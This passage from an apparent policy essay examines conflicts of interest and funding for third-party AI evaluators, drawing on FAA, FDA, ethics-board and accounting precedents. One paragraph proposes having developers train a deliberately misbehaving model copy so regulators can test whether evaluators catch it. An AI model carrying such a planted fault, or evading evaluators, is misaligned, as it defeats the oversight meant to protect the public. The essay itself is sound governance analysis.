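Boeing had also only partly implemented the new structure. Some members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors who controlled members' pay and careers also helped assess the work those members did for the FAA. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working.

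Pressure also affected the regulator. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting them. A law that protects individual reviewers doesn't help much if managers can reverse their decisions. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024.

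The panel's evidence helps show how an employer can keep its influence after the law has forbidden interference. The employer can use ordinary decisions about pay and assignments, and it is hard to prove why a manager made them. None of this proves that the move to company units caused the crashes, or that individually appointed engineers would have prevented them. The panel's job didn't include investigating accidents, and nobody has compared safety findings under the two systems.

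An AI company that pays evaluators to work inside it could do the same. A law could copy the ban on interference, but the evaluators would be better protected if someone else also set their pay and decided where they worked next.

### Ethics boards that nobody has measured

The commercial ethics boards that review drug trials seem to offer a natural test of the auditee-pays model, because a researcher could compare their decisions with those of university boards and see which protected patients better. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the boards after several members of Congress asked in 2020 whether commercial ones were adequately protected against conflicts of interest.

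GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the government lacked the information to judge how well boards of any kind were working. The US health department oversees about 2,300 boards but inspects few of them, and one of its agencies aims for three or four routine inspections a year. The department's agencies hadn't worked out how many inspections they needed. They also hadn't assessed how effective the boards were, according to a passage of the report that Penn Medicine quotes.

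Most boards belong to universities, and these reviewed most of the research on certain experimental drugs between 2012 and 2020. But two large for-profit boards had been buying up others (JD Supra). Senator Warren's office (2023) said the report had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, made worse by private-equity firms buying boards. These concerns about incentives are reasonable, since an owner that wants quick profits may not want its board to turn customers away. But without a measure of review quality, neither critics nor the boards can show whether commercial boards approve more dangerous trials.

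GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure how well boards protect patients. AI regulators could do this from the start by keeping the evidence behind each audit, so that someone could later check whether a pass was justified. If they wait until private evaluators are a large industry, they may end up like the health department, with thousands of decisions and no way to tell which were good.

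### What could work for AI

The Gujarat colleges typically repeated an auditor's reading ten days later, at the same outlet and with the same technology. AI evaluations are harder to check because in many of them the evaluator looks for a dangerous capability and doesn't find one. The model may be safe, or the evaluator may have lacked skill or stopped early to please the developer. If a second evaluator also finds nothing, both may have missed the same capability.

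Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team can check whether the company followed its own safety framework, or rerun a standard test on a saved copy of the model. Rechecks should work best for these parts, and a fund could reasonably pay for accuracy. Paying an evaluator by the number of dangers found would be risky, because it would reward exaggeration.

For the harder parts, a regulator could secretly change something and see whether the auditor reports it, an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues mention. Under the regulator's supervision, a developer could train a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way and give it to the evaluator as if it were the real one. An evaluator that passed the copy would have to explain why. This would catch carelessness more reliably than favouritism, since an evaluator might find the planted fault and still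 hesitate to report a similar one in a real product.

Random assignment would also be less effective in AI. In its first year the Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories, so an auditor had little reason to please any one factory. If only six developers need audits, an evaluator will soon be assigned the same company again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it would in AI, but that would give the evaluator more time to grow close to the company.

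A pooled fund could test whether choosing the evaluator affects the result by copying the comparison between S&P and Moody's. For each new model, the developer would choose one evaluator and the fund would assign another, with the same access and the same questions. If the evaluators chosen by developers were consistently more lenient, that would be good evidence of an effect. The fund would have to rotate evaluators between the two roles to separate the effect of being chosen from differences in skill. With so few developers, it might also need several years of releases to rule out chance.

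## What strict rules cost in expertise and money, and whether public funding brings political pressure

An oversight body can adopt a strict rule only if complying leaves it with enough qualified people and income. AI oversight bodies seem able to meet most rules about individual reviewers today. A cap on fee dependence is much harder to meet, because so few developers buy audits. Public money could make up the lost income, but it gives the government a way to pressure the body.

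### Could the FDA have found experts without conflicts?

The FDA often granted waivers to let experts with conflicts of interest serve on its advisory committees, and it paid for a study of whether those waivers were necessary. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, looked at 16 meetings, where 32 of the 124 standing members had waivers. They scored each member's expertise by averaging four measures: years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and an index of how often other scientists cited them. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31, a gap equivalent to about 260 extra publications.

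The FDA and the drug companies therefore tended to want the same people. But among members with waivers, those with larger financial interests weren't more expert, so the FDA could probably have refused waivers for the largest interests without losing its best scientists. A 2008 FDA policy allowed waivers only for interests below $50,000, according to Psychiatric News. The median interest in the study was $14,500, so most of these members would have been under that limit.

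The researchers then looked for people who could replace the 17 standing members who held waivers at the four meetings with the most waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, with an average expertise score of 0.54. The FDA searched the candidates' published articles for statements about conflicts and found that 32 had disclosed financial ties to drug companies and 30 had said they had none. The other eight had only indirect ties, such as company grants, or had published no statement about conflicts. On paper, the 30 who reported no ties could have replaced the 17 members in every field except pharmacology, where the FDA needed two people and the search found one.

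Ackerley and colleagues still called the prospect of conflict-free panels "speculative". Nobody had asked the candidates whether they would serve, and published statements can be wrong. When the FDA ran the same search on the 17 members, all with known conflicts, it found financial disclosures for only 11. Three had said in print that they had no conflicts. Several consumer and science groups told the head of the FDA that the study's conclusion didn't follow from its data, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say*.

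If the search exposed 11 out of every 17 conflicted candidates, the 32 disclosures imply a rough estimate of 49 conflicted candidates among the 70. About nine of those would have wrongly appeared conflict-free, which leaves roughly 21 suitable candidates for 17 seats. That would fill the seats only if four out of five accept and they work in the right fields.

This estimate relies on a test of just 17 people. It may be too pessimistic, because the search counted ties to any drug company, whereas a waiver depends on the companies affected by a particular meeting. The groups were probably right that the FDA could have replaced many of its conflicted members, but replacing all of them at once would have been difficult.

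The FDA's recruitment methods may have made the shortage worse. GAO reported in 2008 that FDA officials considered word of mouth the most effective way to find members, even though it produced a limited number of names. But a wider search doesn't guarantee that the best candidates will accept. Cooper and Golec found that the committees' average expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts.

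Screening more people also takes time, and Ackerley and colleagues feared this would delay important decisions. Delay could be a bigger problem in AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute aims to finish a standard set of tests in one to two weeks. An oversight body that began checking reviewers' shareholdings when a new model arrived could use up much of that time. It would do better to keep a list of reviewers it has already screened.

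### A much smaller pool of AI evaluators

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI evaluators who own shares in the leading developers or used to work for them, so it is hard to say how many people a strict rule would exclude. The field is small enough that losing even a few would matter.

METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had about 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she says METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money, and that it has to attract people who might otherwise work for the developers. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and up to $578,583 for an investigator of cyber incidents, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer,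 2026).

Demand for these people is growing quickly. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo is providing a team of six for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six for each of the six companies in the White House accord would require 36 people, more than METR's entire staff.

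For former employees of AI developers, the length of any cooling-off period matters a great deal. A rule that excluded anyone who had ever worked for a leading developer would bar METR's founder, for example, but a one-year cooling-off period wouldn't, since she founded the organisation in 2022.

When staff own shares, recusal keeps more reviewers available than exclusion does. Suppose five of the invented evaluator's 20 staff own shares, three in company X and two in company Y. Excluding all five would leave 15 people for every job, while recusal would leave 17 for a review of X and 18 for a review of Y. This advantage disappears if the rule also covers shares in the auditee's competitors, because all five would have to stay out of both reviews.

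Small evaluators can already manage recusal. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Recusal will be harder in narrow specialties, as it was with the FDA's pharmacologists. If only two people at an evaluator can examine a model's internal workings and both own shares in its developer, the evaluator has to borrow a specialist from elsewhere, delay the work or grant an exception.

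### How many clients an independent evaluator needs

Limits on fees are also hard to meet when an evaluator has few clients. If its only income is equal fees from five companies, each provides 20% of the total. It would need seven clients to bring each one's share below 15%, the main threshold in the international ethics code for accountants.

IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) sets out what an audit firm must do above that threshold when the client is a "public interest entity", a category that includes companies listed on a stock exchange. If one such client provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant would reduce the risk enough and, if so, get that review before issuing its opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm must stop auditing the client.

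The code allows an exception if an outside accountant reviews the work every year and a regulator or professional body agrees that keeping the auditor is in the public interest, for example because no other suitable firm exists. For other clients the threshold is 30%, and the firm has to consider an outside review only after five years. The hypothetical evaluator, which gets 60% of its income from X, would exceed both thresholds.

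An evaluator with too few clients can still keep each one below 15% of its income if it has enough income from elsewhere. Five clients providing exactly 15% each make up 75%, so the other 25% has to come from other sources.

| Clients paying equal fees | Each client's share with no other income | Share of total income needed from elsewhere to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
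| 3 | 33% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | None |

Developers will rarely pay equal amounts, which makes the threshold much harder to meet. If six companies each pay an evaluator $2 million a year, the evaluator needs only about $1.3 million from other sources. If one of them pays $4 million because it releases more models, the evaluator needs about $12.7 million from other sources, almost as much as the $14 million it collects in fees.

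Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, as saying that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped. Many evaluators have other commercial relationships with companies they might assess.

The accountants' approach may therefore suit AI better than an immediate ban. An evaluator that earned more than 15% of its income from one developer could keep that client if a second evaluator rechecked its work. Duflo and colleagues' tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that rechecking can help even when the audited company pays the auditor. Five years would be too long to wait before requiring a change of evaluator, since a developer could release several generations of models in that time. The exception for a lack of alternatives would also need strict limits, because almost any AI evaluator could claim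 it today.

Free services complicate the calculation. OpenAI donated credits worth roughly $400,000 for METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, according to Ottenheimer, a critic of the arrangement. If those credits counted as income, they would make up more than 15% of the total for any evaluator with an income below about $2.7 million. For an evaluator with a much larger income, they would hardly affect the percentage. But an investigator may have no other way to get access to an unreleased model, so even a small donation can give the developer influence that a cap on fees would not limit.

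### Replacing fees with donations

METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, shows that a strict funding rule is possible if donors are generous enough. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* in August 2026. Even if all 35 employees earned $503,000, their pay would total less than $18 million a year, so the commitments would cover about four years of salaries. METR would also have to pay for computing and other expenses.

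METR's rules seem to have become stricter. An older post by Barnes appears to say that METR would accept gifts from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts. An evaluator with fewer donors might not be able to make the same change.

Donations can also leave an organisation dependent on one source. Epoch AI, which researches and measures AI progress, lists in *Our Funding* a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coefficient Giving as the dominant source of recommendations on AI safety grants. It also cites Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped METR investigate the OpenAI incident, as an example of how an organisation's income can almost disappear from one year to the next when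 a few large grants end.

A donor like this has less obvious reason than the company under review to want a lenient report. But if one donor funds several evaluators, its views about which risks matter could influence all of them, and losing its support could force them all to close at once. An oversight body should therefore publish the share of its income that comes from each large donor, as well as from each client.

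METR has a broader mix of funders. It lists several foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. If a government disliked one of METR's reports and withdrew a grant, METR could keep operating as long as the grant was a small enough part of its income.

### The US centre and the White House

Governments usually have even more control over their own institutes. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). One director lost the job in April, days after being hired. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the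 centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly disappeared from public view. More recently, its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff.

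Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. They also worry that treating AI safety as a national security matter gives the government a reason to keep more of its decisions secret. Such interference would undermine much of the case for government evaluators, because a company could avoid a harsh finding by lobbying the president's staff instead of offering the evaluators money or jobs.

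Supporters think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget. That is plausible, since a senior official who took its work seriously might persuade a company to cooperate or get the centre more staff. A neglected testing centre can't do much to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

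There is no known case of the White House changing a finding. The centre also seems to have stopped publishing reports before the request for informal reporting, so that request may not be the reason it stopped. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its findings from before and after the change, so they can't tell which side is right. Requiring the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous technical details, would help settle the question whatever the White House intended.

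More money would help the US centre hire staff. If it paid each employee $503,000, as some of METR's job advertisements have offered, its whole budget would cover about 20 people, with nothing left for computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the US centre's budget, or roughly $80 million a year, so it can afford a much larger team. But a bigger budget doesn't by itself stop ministers from influencing the institute's work.

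Public funding also doesn't address the personal interests of an institute's staff. AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy from independence and an "absence of conflicts of interest". Whether a government institute achieves both depends on its rules about staff shareholdings and future jobs, as well as its budget.

Appointments can also bring political pressure. Ukraine, for example, complained about an expert whom Russia nominated to the UN panel. A government that wanted to protect its institute could give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, and commit funding for several years. A new administration would then find it harder to replace the director over one unwelcome report, though a legislature could still cut the budget later.

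### What oversight bodies can adopt now

Declarations of interests, company-by-company recusal and a ban on pay that depends on results need no new source of money. Apollo Research already recuses staff and charges the companies it evaluates market rates, but refuses pay that depends on results. It also rejects separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Briefly barring lead reviewers from joining a developer they have reviewed looks feasible too, although it would make recruitment harder in a field that already struggles to hire.

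Evaluators can also demand better publication terms without finding another funder. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can disclose that it made a cut and whether it agreed with the cut. But Anthropic's terms for other evaluators vary, and SecureBio, which does narrower reviews of biological risks, still needs the company's permission to publish.

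OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. According to Zvi, OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be cut simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Stronger terms would cost OpenAI little money, but an evaluator can insist on them only if it can afford to turn the work down.

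Regulators should wait to impose a hard cap on fee dependence until a pooled fund, a compulsory levy or public grants can provide enough other income. Until then, evaluators could publish the share of their income that comes from each client and accept outside review when any client's share exceeds 15%. If regulators imposed the cap first, some specialist evaluators would probably have to close or turn away their largest client, and regulators might exempt most of the rest.
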